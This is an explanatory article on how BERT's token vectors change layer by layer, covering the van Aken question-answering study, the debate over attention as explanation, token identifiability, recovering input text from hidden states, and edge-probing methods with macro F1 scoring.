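# Probing, projecting and clustering BERT's token vectors layer by layer

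## BERT, question answering and the 2019 layer study

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural network that reads a text and returns a vector, or list of numbers, for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced it in *BERT* (2018). The network is a stack of 12 or 24 layers of the same design. Each layer takes in one vector per token and passes on one vector per token, so an observer can follow a single token's vector from the bottom of the stack to the top. Van Aken, Winter and colleagues did this in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (2019), using BERT models that answer questions about a passage, to find out whether the layers go through recognisable steps on the way to an answer.

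BERT is now an old model, but encoders like it, which turn text into vectors and do not write text, are still heavily used. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) lists their uses as text classification, tagging names, re-ranking search results and the embedding models behind document retrieval. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) adds filtering training data for large language models and reward modelling for reinforcement learning. These jobs require processing huge volumes of text, which encoders can do with little compute.

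Most newer encoders descend from ModernBERT, which accepts up to 8,192 tokens, compared with BERT's 512, and was trained on 2 trillion tokens of English according to *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026). *MoganBERT-TR* (2026) notes that ModernBERT's design has become the usual basis for single-language encoders, and mmBERT extends it to more than 1,800 languages. Other groups convert text-generating models into encoders, an approach that *NeoMME* (2026) surveys. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, Park and colleagues report 91.0 for their own UltraBERT, while Shtopko and colleagues cite 84.7 for the smaller of the two original BERT models. All of these encoders still produce one vector per token per layer, so the 2019 study's method can be applied to them, though its findings may not hold.

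### From text to token vectors

BERT first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces. A common word is usually one token and a rare word becomes several. A classification token, CLS, goes at the front of the input, and a separator token, SEP, marks the boundary between two texts. For question answering, the input is CLS, the question, SEP, the passage and a final SEP. Van Aken and colleagues use one example throughout that pairs the question "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?" with a passage about detention in schools.

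Each token then receives a starting vector, which is the sum of three learned vectors:

$$h_i^{(0)} = E_{\text{token}}(x_i) + E_{\text{segment}}(s_i) + E_{\text{position}}(i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the word piece at position $i$, and $s_i$ records whether it belongs to the first text (the question) or the second (the passage). BERT has position vectors for only 512 places, so it cannot process a longer input. The three parts of the sum share the same coordinates, with none reserved for position. Researchers call this sum, after a rescaling step, layer 0.

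Every block after that has two parts, self-attention and a feed-forward network. Self-attention moves information between tokens. The block multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$ and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

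Token $i$ then receives the weighted sum $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, where the $\alpha_{ij}$ are the attention weights. The query and key vectors have length $d$, which is 64 in BERT. A block runs this procedure several times in parallel, in units called heads that each use different matrices, and combines the results. BERT is bidirectional because the index $j$ runs over the whole input, to the left and right of token $i$. In GPT-2, a text-generating model that van Aken and colleagues use for comparison, a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it.

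The feed-forward network processes each token separately, so any information about the question in the vector at "detention" must have come through attention. The network expands each vector to four times its length, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks it back. After both the attention step and the feed-forward step, the block adds that step's input to its output and normalises the sum.

Devlin and colleagues released BERT in two sizes. BERT-base has 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters. BERT-large has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters.

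### Pre-training, fine-tuning and the answer head

BERT is trained in two stages. The first, pre-training, uses ordinary text: 800 million words from books and 2,500 million from English Wikipedia. The procedure picks 15% of the token positions at random. It puts a special mask token at 80% of these, puts a random token at 10%, and leaves the original in place at the other 10%. The model must predict the original token at each picked position from the last layer's vector there. Devlin and colleagues mixed the three cases because the mask token never occurs in later use, and a model that had learned to work only on masked positions would do worse without it. During pre-training, the model also learns to predict whether the second of two stretches of text really followed the first, which is true half the time.

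Using context from both directions matters a great deal for question answering. Devlin and colleagues trained a version of BERT-base that used only the context to the left of each token and left out the second training exercise, next-sentence prediction. Its F1 score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct answers, was 77.8 on the question-answering dataset SQuAD, compared with 88.5 for the standard model. Leaving out next-sentence prediction alone lowered the score by only 0.6 points.

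Fine-tuning is the second stage. The researcher adds a small output head for the task and trains the whole network further on labelled examples. For question answering the head is tiny. It consists of a start vector $S$ and an end vector $E$, each as long as a token vector. With $T_i$ for the last layer's vector at position $i$, the probability that the answer begins there is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}}$$

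and the same formula with $E$ gives the end. The model scores a candidate answer from $i$ to $j$ as $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$ and returns the candidate with the highest score, provided that $j$ does not come before $i$.

This head only compares token vectors with two fixed directions, so the layers below must find the answer. By the last layer, the first and last tokens of the answer must stand out along those directions. The design therefore requires some separation between the answer and the other tokens at the top of the network.

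### What the 2019 study asked

van Aken and colleagues set out four questions. Do transformers (the family of networks built from such blocks) answer questions by breaking them into parts, as people do? Do specific layers solve different tasks? How does fine-tuning change the network's inner state? And can a look at the layers help explain why a model got an answer wrong?

The 2019 study trained probes, small classifiers that test what a layer's vectors contain. It also plotted the vectors on a plane using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most. Based on both methods, the study described four phases that a question passes through.

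### Attention weights or token vectors

The obvious alternative to studying token vectors was to study attention weights, which seem to show which words the model relied on and are easy to read as a heat map. Jain and Wallace (2019) objected to using the weights as explanations in *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

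They found little support for either. The rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based measure of importance was about 0.37 on film reviews and 0.20 on questions about news articles, where 1 would be full agreement and 0 none. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged, and they often found them. In one negative review, the trained model attended to the word "waste", but substitute weights that stressed "was" produced the same prediction.

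In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation results but disputed the substitution test. Jain and Wallace had swapped in new weights after training, one example at a time, whereas a real model computes its weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. A yes-or-no classifier also reduces a whole review, 179 tokens on average, to a single number, so one would expect many weightings to give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the learned weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the learned weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an adversarial model trained to attend differently. The learned weights evidently carry some information about which words matter. Later work did not settle the dispute. *Attention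 Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites an argument that the answer depends heavily on the task.

Neither of the 2019 papers tested a transformer. Their main experiments used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top, so the objection applies to BERT only by analogy. *VisBERT* (van Aken, Winter and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up paper on a visualisation tool, presents token vectors as a complement to attention rather than a replacement for it. That claim seems appropriately modest. A token vector shows the result of a whole block, including all the attention heads and the feed-forward network, while an attention weight shows only one part of that computation.

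But token vectors share one of attention's problems. Jain and Wallace suspected that attention was misleading in their networks because the vector at each position already mixed in the surrounding words, so a weight on a position was not a weight on the word there. BERT's vectors do this too, so after several layers, the vector behind a point labeled "detention" in a plot also holds a good deal of information about the rest of the passage. And even if a vector contains some information, the model may not use it.

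### Three datasets

The study needed labelled questions, and van Aken and colleagues deliberately chose three very different collections.

SQuAD is the most natural of the study's datasets. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers write 107,785 questions on paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlight the answers in the text. To answer most questions, a reader has to match the question to a sentence that says the same thing differently. In a sample of 192 questions, 64.1% involved a different sentence structure, 33.3% involved synonyms, and 13.6% required combining several sentences. van Aken and colleagues used version 1.1, in which every question has an answer in the passage.

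bAbI, from *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015), is a set of 20 artificial tasks with a vocabulary of about 230 words. Each isolates one skill, such as chaining two statements. The example that recurs in the study asks "What is Emily afraid of?" The passage states that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of cats, among several irrelevant sentences about sheep and mice. Sentences that the reader needs for the answer are supporting facts, and both bAbI and HotpotQA mark them.

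HotpotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains 113,000 questions that require information from more than one document. *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* (2019) describes its original distractor setting, in which each question comes with two relevant paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones. Together, the ten paragraphs average about 900 words, which is too long for BERT. Van Aken and colleagues cut the distracting material by a factor of 2.7 and left out the yes-or-no questions, which were 7% of the total. They also made an easier version that keeps only the supporting facts. The short contexts made the individual token vectors easier to tell apart in the plots.

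### Models and scores

The study analyses BERT-base for SQuAD and bAbI, but BERT-large for HotpotQA, because the smaller model did not give adequate results there. Any contrast between HotpotQA and the other two datasets is therefore also a contrast between a 24-layer and a 12-layer network. The 2019 paper wrongly gives the vector length of BERT-base as 512, perhaps through confusion with the input limit of 512 tokens. *VisBERT* gives the correct figure, 768.

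van Aken and colleagues fine-tuned each model for five epochs (passes through the training data) and kept the version that did best on held-out questions. They did the same with the small GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters.

| Dataset | BERT size analysed | Earlier baseline | BERT | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | base | 77.2 | 87.9 | 74.9 |
| HotpotQA, shortened distractor version | large | 66.0 | 56.8 | 54.0 |
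| HotpotQA, supporting facts only | large | 66.0 | 80.4 | 64.6 |
| bAbI | base | 42.0 | 93.4 | 99.9 |

The paper does not name the metric, but the SQuAD figure is almost certainly F1, since Devlin and colleagues report an F1 of 88.5 for BERT-base and an exact-match score of 80.8. They list a human F1 of 91.2, so the SQuAD model was good but a few points below human performance.

BERT did worse than the baseline on the distractor version of HotpotQA. The comparison is rough, because the baseline figure comes from Yang and colleagues, while van Aken and colleagues had altered the contexts. But the same architecture gained 23.6 points once the distracting sentences were removed, which suggests that it had trouble picking out the relevant sentences. Because the distractor model often fails at its task, its layers are weaker evidence about how BERT finds an answer than the SQuAD model's layers.

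GPT-2 performed worse than BERT on every dataset except bAbI, which it solved almost completely. When one BERT model had to learn all 20 bAbI tasks, most of its errors came from two tasks about positions and directions.

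## What stays in place when a token passes through the layers

Following a token through BERT makes sense only if the vector at its position is still related to that token several layers up. BERT keeps a separate vector for each position at every layer, so there is always a fifth vector, but researchers had to measure whether it still represents the fifth token.

### The update at one position

Each layer returns as many vectors as it receives, so we can write the output of layer $\ell$ as a matrix $H^{(\ell)}$ with one row for each of the $n$ tokens. The layer computes row $i$ in two steps:

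$$u_i = \mathrm{LN}\Big(h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{a=1}^{12} W_a \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}^{(a)} v_j^{(a)}\Big)$$

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{LN}\big(u_i + \mathrm{FFN}(u_i)\big)$$

The index $a$ runs over the 12 attention heads, and a learned matrix $W_a$ turns each head's 64 numbers back into 768. FFN is the feed-forward network, and LN is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean $\mu_x$ of a vector's own coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

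$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu_x}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta$$

Other positions enter only through the sum over $j$. The first term inside each bracket is a residual connection, so the layer adds what it computes to the old vector instead of replacing that vector. It is therefore natural to treat $h_i^{(1)}, h_i^{(2)}, \dots$ as successive states of one thing.

The residual connection makes it easy for a vector to keep its content, but does not guarantee it. The formula does not limit the size of the attention term, which could outweigh the old vector or cancel part of it. BERT also normalises after each addition, so it rescales the old content twice per layer. GPT-2 and many later models instead normalise the input to each step, so the running sum passes upward without rescaling.

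### Word order and position embeddings

The update has no notion of word order. Suppose we shuffle the rows of the input with a permutation matrix $P$, so that $H$ becomes $PH$. For one head with query, key and value matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the table of attention scores $S = HQ(HK)^\top/\sqrt{d}$ becomes $PSP^\top$: the same scores, with rows and columns shuffled. Turning each row into weights does not depend on the order of the entries, so the weights $A$ become $PAP^\top$. The head's output is then

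$$PAP^\top \, PHV = P\,(AHV)$$

because $P^\top P$ is the identity matrix. The other steps handle each row separately, so a whole layer $F$ satisfies $F(PH) = P\,F(H)$, and so does a stack of layers. Reordering the input only reorders the output.

Without position embeddings, BERT would give each word the same vector in "wolves are afraid of cats" and "cats are afraid of wolves". The passage about school punishments contains "detention" three times, and all three would have identical vectors from the input through every layer, so the answer head would have to give them equal probability. In GPT-2, tokens cannot attend to later tokens, which breaks this symmetry even without position embeddings.

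The position embeddings are therefore BERT's only source of information about word order. They are added once, before the first layer, and any later trace of position in a vector, including a tendency to attend to nearby words, comes from them.

### Whether vector i still represents token i

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that many studies had assumed that a vector keeps the identity of its input word. To test this, they defined a token vector $h_i^{(\ell)}$ as identifiable if some function maps it back to the token's starting vector, here written $x_i$. Their function applies a learned map $g_\ell$ from layer $\ell$ to the input space, then finds the nearest input vector in the same text. The identifiability rate is the percentage of tokens for which this nearest vector is $x_i$.

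Brunner and colleagues took 408 examples, with 21,723 tokens in total, from the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, a collection of sentence pairs. They ran these through BERT-base without fine-tuning and trained a separate map for each layer on 70% of the data, using 15% to decide when to stop training and 15% for testing. They kept all the tokens of a sentence in the same set and repeated the procedure ten times with different splits. Random guessing would succeed 1.7% of the time.

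Without a learned map, the lookup works well up to layer 4 because the vectors stay close to their inputs, and then the recovery rate falls roughly linearly. A learned linear map does much better. Its recovery rate declines only slowly with depth, and it still recovers 93% of the tokens at layer 12 when the lookup compares the angles between vectors. Straight-line distance gives worse results. Even a small neural network trained with that measure recovered only 82% at layer 11. Brunner and colleagues infer that BERT stores identity mostly in a vector's direction and less in its length. Two other sets of sentences gave similar results.

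They also tested whether a map trained on one layer works on others. A map trained on layer 1 falls below 70% at layers 11 and 12. One trained on layer 12 gets 94% there and does even better on almost all the earlier layers. Some directions may carry a token's identity through every layer, while others carry it at first and later take on different content. A map trained on layer 12 could only have learned the directions that still carry identity there, which would explain why it also works on earlier layers.

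The test is easier than it may sound because the lookup chooses among the few dozen tokens of one text, not the 30,000 entries of the vocabulary. And since $x_i$ includes the position embedding, a vector that kept only its position could also be matched to the right token. Brunner and colleagues doubt that position explains the result, because earlier work had found that BERT loses much of its positional information after layer 3, but they did not run the test with the position embedding removed from the target.

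When Brunner and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two classification tasks, the last layer changed the vectors' lengths considerably but their angles much less. Those tasks use only the CLS vector, while the answer head in van Aken's models uses every vector. So the 93% is not a safe estimate for the last layer of a question-answering model.

### How much of a vector comes from its own token

A vector from which we can recover a token may still consist mostly of other things. To find out how much, Brunner and colleagues measured how strongly each vector reacts to a small change in each input token. The contribution of input token $i$ to the vector at position $j$ in layer $\ell$ is

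$$c_{i,j}^{\ell} = \frac{\lVert \partial h_j^{(\ell)} / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial h_j^{(\ell)} / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

so that the contributions to any one vector add up to 1. The share of a vector's own token shrinks quickly:

| Layer | Median contribution of the token's own input | Vectors to which another token contributes more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
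| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

Context supplies more than two thirds of the typical token vector after one layer, and nearly nine tenths at the last layer. The original token is always the largest single contributor in the first three layers. After that, another token contributes more in a growing share of cases, reaching 30% at layer 11. Nouns, verbs and adjectives keep more of their own input than determiners, prepositions and pronouns do.

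A linear map recovers 93% of tokens from their vectors, even though the original token contributes only about 11% of its vector. One reason is that the other 89% is spread over many tokens. In an average text of 58 tokens, each of the other 57 contributes about 1.6%, so the original usually contributes the most. This cannot be the whole explanation, because some other token contributes more than the original in 30% of last-layer vectors, while the map fails on only 7%. In at least 23% of the vectors, then, the map recovers the original even though another token contributes more.

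The two measurements also capture different things. The contribution measures how far a vector moves in any direction when an input changes. The learned map can ignore most of the 768 dimensions and use only those where the original token left a consistent mark. If context mostly moves the vector in other directions, it can account for most of the total contribution while the token remains identifiable. Brunner and colleagues suggest that vectors retain some identity information of this kind, but do not settle exactly how mixing and identity are related.

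Most of a token's context comes from nearby. The closest neighbours contribute the most at the first, middle and last layers, though the share from distant tokens grows with depth. CLS is an exception, drawing mainly on the tokens around the first SEP, where the two sentences meet. This makes sense for a model trained to judge whether one text follows another. Individual words can also draw on more distant tokens. In one paraphrase pair about a company's growth strategy, the vector at "fit" draws on nearby tokens at first, and in the later layers on its object, "strategy", and the word with the same meaning in the other sentence. A question-answering model would need such links between the question and the passage.

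These figures show that the mixing Jain and Wallace suspected in their own networks occurs in BERT. Brunner and colleagues describe a second problem with using attention weights as explanations, which applies directly to transformers. A head's value vectors span at most 64 dimensions, so if the text has more than 65 tokens, infinitely many sets of weights give the same output. For a full SQuAD input of 384 tokens, the weights can shift in at least 319 independent directions without changing the output.

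### Information held at other tokens

If vectors absorb context, some information about a word will be present at other words' positions. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, measured this with generated five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge". They trained a small classifier on BERT-base's last-layer vector for one word to answer a yes-or-no question about another word, such as whether the subject is plural or whether it is animate. Each task had 4,000 training sentences and 1,000 test sentences.

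Klafka and Ettinger designed the sentences so that a word's form would not reveal the tested features of the other words. Past-tense verbs, for example, have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so "questioned" alone does not reveal how many lawyers there were. As a check, they ran the same tests on GloVe vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. These vectors scored at chance on every word except the target itself.

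BERT's vectors did far better. The number and animacy of both nouns were easy to read from the vector of any word in the sentence. The subject's gender could be read almost perfectly from the subject's own vector, but with only about 75% accuracy from the other words, where guessing would give 50%. Tense was the hardest of the verb's properties to read. The pattern held when the words were farther apart, as in "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge", so closeness alone does not explain it.

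A word's exact identity spreads to other tokens' vectors less well than its general features do. When the classifier had to pick the subject out of 30 candidates using another word's vector, it scored well above chance but well below 100%. Similarly, Brunner and colleagues, with their own method, could recover neighbouring tokens from a vector, but much less reliably than the token at that position. Recovery became even less reliable as distance or depth increased. On this evidence, a late-layer vector at "detention" identifies its own word quite specifically and carries a rougher description of the words around it.

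Some tokens hold more of the shared information than others. Information about position generally fades through the layers, and what remains is concentrated in the tokens that end a sentence. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, averaged the token vectors of a sentence, trained a probe on the average, and used gradients to find which tokens the probe's answer depended on. One probe estimated the number of words in the sentence. Its accuracy fell from 0.91 at the first layer to 0.44 at the last, and in the higher layers it depended mainly on SEP and the full stop. When these two tokens were plotted across many sentences, they were still ordered by position near the top of the network, while "the" and "and" were not.

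BERT's vocabulary marks a piece that continues a word with two hash signs, so the ending "##s" is the final "s" of a word that the tokenizer has split. It can mark a plural noun or a present-tense verb. Both uses start as the same token, but they form separate clusters after the first few layers. Irregular plurals such as "men" and "children" fall near the plural cluster, which suggests that the vectors have come to reflect grammatical function as well as spelling.

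Mohebbi and colleagues also swapped pairs of adjacent words, turning "at the" into "the at". The vectors of the swapped words changed more than those of the other words, and the size of the change rose and fell across the layers along with the probe's ability to detect a swap. So the information about the swap is largely in the vectors of the misplaced words, and a researcher who looked only at CLS or at an average could miss where the swap happened.

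### Why tokens group by sentence

van Aken and colleagues plotted the layer-7 vectors of their SQuAD example with a colour for each sentence of the input, and found that tokens from the same sentence lay together. They credit the position embedding, whose effects, they argue, last into very late layers even though BERT adds it only once.

Mixing of local context would produce the same pattern. If each vector takes most of its context from nearby words, the vectors in a sentence take in much of the same information and become more similar, even if none of them still records its position. The other findings favour this explanation, since contributions are mostly local at every depth and information about the position of ordinary words fades well before the top layer. Shared subject matter may add to the effect, because a sentence about lunch breaks and school days will contain related words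 anyway.

The two explanations overlap. Attention could not favour neighbours without position embeddings, so position is almost certainly part of the cause. The disagreement is about whether the layer-7 vectors still contain position, or only the results of earlier mixing that depended on it.

One could test this by moving a sentence to another place in the passage. Its vectors should move towards those of its new neighbours if retained position causes the grouping, and stay largely as they were if mixing within the sentence does. One could also check whether the vectors separate at sentence boundaries. Position changes by one step across a full stop, as it does between any two adjacent words, so position alone predicts a continuous trail of points, not separate groups. Van Aken and colleagues ran neither check, and their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of one example. The evidence for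 mixing is also limited here, because it comes from BERT models without question-answering training. Local mixing seems the better explanation, but this is not settled.

### Recovering the whole text

Later work examines whether the vectors determine the entire input, not only the token at one position. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in a large class of text-generating models, the final-layer vector at the last token does, because different inputs always give different vectors. This property, called injectivity, holds with probability one when the model's parameters start at random and then go through any finite number of gradient-descent steps.

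The proof treats the squared distance between the last-token vectors of two different texts as a function of the model's parameters. Because every component of the network is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this distance is either zero for every choice of parameters or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw will miss. Finding one choice of parameters that gives the two texts different vectors rules out the first case. If the texts differ in length or in the last token, a network that passes its input through unchanged is enough. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position. Finally, the proof shows that gradient descent cannot move the parameters from a region of positive volume into the measure-zero set.

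Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for counterexamples by comparing the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs. They found no two the same in any layer of any model they tested. Their algorithm SIPIT recovers the text from the vectors of a single layer. It finds the first token by trying candidates until one reproduces the first vector, keeps that token fixed, and moves on to the second. In a test on GPT-2 with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token.

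Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a slower method that adjusts a continuous vector until it reproduces the target hidden state, then chooses a real token. From GPT-2's last layer, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with a longer search over more candidates. It failed mostly on common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. SIPIT recovered every prompt on which the two methods were compared, so these failures came from the search, not from missing information.

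The theorem does not strictly cover BERT, because it is about models in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Much of the argument would still apply, since Nikolaou and colleagues show that attention without this restriction is just as smooth, and their separating example works for both kinds. But they assume normalisation before each step. In BERT, normalisation follows the residual addition, so setting a layer's other weights to zero no longer passes every input through unchanged, and the example would need adapting. The part of the proof about training would also need new work, because BERT learns from masked words and sentence pairs, and Devlin and colleagues trained it with Adam, which adapts its step sizes, instead of plain gradient descent. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) contains a related proof for all of a layer's token vectors taken together,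 but Nikolaou and colleagues note that it holds only for randomly initialised networks. It is reasonable to expect BERT to be injective, but no one has yet proved it.

SIPIT does not transfer to BERT because it relies on the first vector depending only on the first token. In BERT, every vector depends on the whole input, so there is no token to solve first, and trying every combination of tokens is infeasible for all but the shortest texts.

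Even a complete proof that BERT's vectors determine the text at every layer would reveal little about what a layer represents, because anything that follows from the text would then follow from the vectors of any layer. The vectors at layer 0 already determine the question and the passage, and hence the answer "detention", before the network has processed them. An answer head attached there would fail, because its simple comparison can pick up the answer only after the later layers have put it into a suitable form. An information-theoretic version of this point is a well-known objection to probing.

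We learn more about the layers from Brunner's experiment than from injectivity, because the experiment uses only a linear map and a lookup to extract information from the vectors. Layers differ in how easily a piece of information can be extracted this way, and in which vectors lie close together. Injectivity requires only that different prompts do not produce identical vectors. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Nikolaou and colleagues found two prompts whose vectors were 0.001 apart. That is enough for the theorem, but the two vectors would look like a single point in a plot.

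## How a probe tests what a layer encodes

A layer's vectors may determine the whole text, so probing is useful for measuring how easily a classifier can extract a particular property from them. Van Aken and colleagues measured this with edge probing, which Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) introduced in *What Do You Learn from Context?* Each example has a sentence, one or two marked spans of tokens, and a label for the span or for the link (the "edge") between two spans. The probe receives the spans and only has to predict the label. A system that tags names in raw text must also find the names, so its scores are not comparable with a probe's.

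### One coreference pair, step by step

Two expressions corefer if they refer to the same thing. One of Tenney and colleagues' examples is "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", with "Disney" and "it" as the marked spans and "true" as the label.

The researcher freezes BERT so that training the probe cannot change the vectors being tested, then runs the whole sentence through BERT. The researcher keeps only the layer-$n$ vectors for "Disney" and "it". The probe never receives the words in between, so any information it uses about them must already be in those two vectors.

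Spans vary in length, so the probe next pools each one into a single vector of fixed length. In Tenney and colleagues' version, a learned matrix $A$ and offset $b$ shrink every token vector to 256 numbers, and a learned vector $w$ sets how much each token in the span counts:

$$e_i = A h_i^{(n)} + b, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(w \cdot e_i)}{\sum_{k \in \text{span}} \exp(w \cdot e_k)}, \qquad r = \sum_{i \in \text{span}} a_i e_i$$

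The probe has separate parameters for each of the two spans, so it can extract different information from a name and a pronoun. If a span is a single token, its weight is 1 and $r$ is the shrunken vector. The probe joins the two results into a list of 512 numbers and feeds it to a two-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network that outputs a probability for each label.

Training changes only the probe's parameters, raising the probability of "true" for this pair and of the correct label for about 248,000 others. The pairs come from OntoNotes 5.0, an annotated text corpus. OntoNotes marks only the mentions that corefer, so Tenney and colleagues used all remaining pairs of mentions as negative examples. The researcher then scores the probe on held-out pairs and trains a new probe for the next layer.

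Van Aken and colleagues followed this procedure for all 12 layers of BERT-base and all 24 of BERT-large, with and without question-answering training. Five tasks require 60 probes for a 12-layer model. The OntoNotes sentences come without a question, so a coreference probe tests how a question-answering model processes ordinary sentences, which may differ from how it processes a passage when answering a question about it.

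### The five tasks

Van Aken and colleagues took three tasks from Tenney's suite that they considered prerequisites for understanding language, and added two that matter for question answering.

| Task | What the probe labels | Labels | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity labelling | one name | 18 categories, such as person or organisation | OntoNotes 5.0 |
| Coreference | two mentions | same entity or not | OntoNotes 5.0 |
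| Relation classification | two entities | 19: nine relations in either direction, plus "other" | SemEval 2010 Task 8 |
| Question type | a whole question | types within six broad groups | Li and Roth's question collection |
| Supporting facts | a sentence, given a question | relevant or irrelevant | SQuAD, HotpotQA and bAbI |

In the Disney sentence, "Disney" has the entity label organisation. A typical relation example marks "burst" and "pressure" in a sentence about a burst caused by water pressure, and its label is cause-effect, along with the direction. The relation data have about 6,900 training examples, far fewer than the OntoNotes sets.

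The six groups of questions are abbreviation, entity, description, human, location and numeric value. The 2019 paper divides them into 500 finer types, but Li and Roth's scheme has only 50. The error probably comes from the number of test questions, which is 500. The paper also does not specify whether the probe had to predict the broad group or the finer type, which would be much harder.

Van Aken and colleagues built a separate supporting-facts task from each question-answering dataset. HotpotQA and bAbI already label the relevant sentences. In bAbI's eight-sentence passage about Emily, only "Emily is a wolf" and "Wolves are afraid of cats" are labeled relevant. SQuAD has no such labels, so they treated the sentence containing the answer as the supporting fact and dropped every question whose passage was a single sentence. In the example about school punishments, "detention" occurs in all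 three sentences, so searching for the word would mark the whole passage as relevant. The label presumably follows the occurrence that the crowdworkers highlighted.

A probe can solve the SQuAD task by detecting the answer. The answer head requires the answer to stand out at the last layer, which partly accounts for a good score near the top of the network. Detecting the answer is not enough in bAbI, where, for example, the supporting fact "Emily is a wolf" does not contain the answer "cats".

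### Three ways to compare layers

A probe on layer $n$ alone shows how well a classifier can read a property from that layer. The score can fall from one layer to the next, which can reveal that a layer has made the property harder to read. But Tenney, Das and Pavlick argued in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) that such a probe cannot show where BERT first resolves an example, because the relevant information may be spread over several layers and BERT may discard some of it higher up. They used two other designs.

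In the first of these, the probe receives a learned weighted sum of all the layers, including the embeddings at layer 0:

$$\bar h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} w_\ell\, h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad w_\ell = \frac{e^{a_\ell}}{\sum_{m=0}^{L} e^{a_m}}$$

Training sets the scale $\gamma$ and the numbers $a_\ell$ together with the rest of the probe. The weights $w_\ell$ add up to one, and their centre of gravity is

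$$C = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, w_\ell$$

The centre of gravity indicates which layers a probe draws on when it can use them all. A high value means that the probe relies mostly on upper layers. In BERT-large, however, $C = 12$ could mean that all the weight is on layer 12 or that all 25 weights are equal. Tenney, Das and Pavlick therefore also reported how far the weights are from equal. Equal weights do not necessarily mean equal contributions, because the vectors they multiply may differ in length.

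The other design is cumulative. The researcher trains one probe on layer 0, another on a weighted sum of layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. The gain from layer $\ell$ is the difference between two successive scores on evaluation data, and the expected layer averages the layer numbers using these gains:

$$\Delta_\ell = \text{Score}(P_\ell) - \text{Score}(P_{\ell-1}), \qquad E = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

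The expected layer estimates roughly how many layers BERT needs before the probe can label an example correctly. Suppose the scores for layers 0 to 4 are 70, 80, 85, 85 and 90. The gains are 10, 5, 0 and 5, so the expected layer is $(1 \cdot 10 + 2 \cdot 5 + 3 \cdot 0 + 4 \cdot 5)/20 = 2$. This average excludes examples the probe already labels correctly at layer 0 and those it never labels correctly. It is approximate because an F1 score is not an average over examples, and because an extra layer can make the probe less accurate, which produces a negative gain.

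If BERT's last layer lost its information about names, a single-layer probe's score would drop there, but a cumulative probe's score would stay roughly level because its sum would still include the lower layers. Van Aken's single-layer design is therefore suited to studying what fine-tuning erases, while the cumulative design is suited to finding the layer at which a property first becomes available.

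### Macro F1 and the majority class

Van Aken and colleagues scored their probes in macro F1. For each class, precision ($P$) is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are right, and recall ($R$) is the share of the true cases that it finds. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, and macro F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

If 90 of 100 sentences are irrelevant to the question, a probe that always answers "irrelevant" has an accuracy of 90%. For the irrelevant class, its precision is 0.9 and its recall is 1, so F1 is about 0.95. For the relevant class, F1 is 0 because the probe finds none of the 10 relevant sentences. The macro F1 is the average of the two scores, about 0.47, which is far below the accuracy because it gives both classes equal weight.

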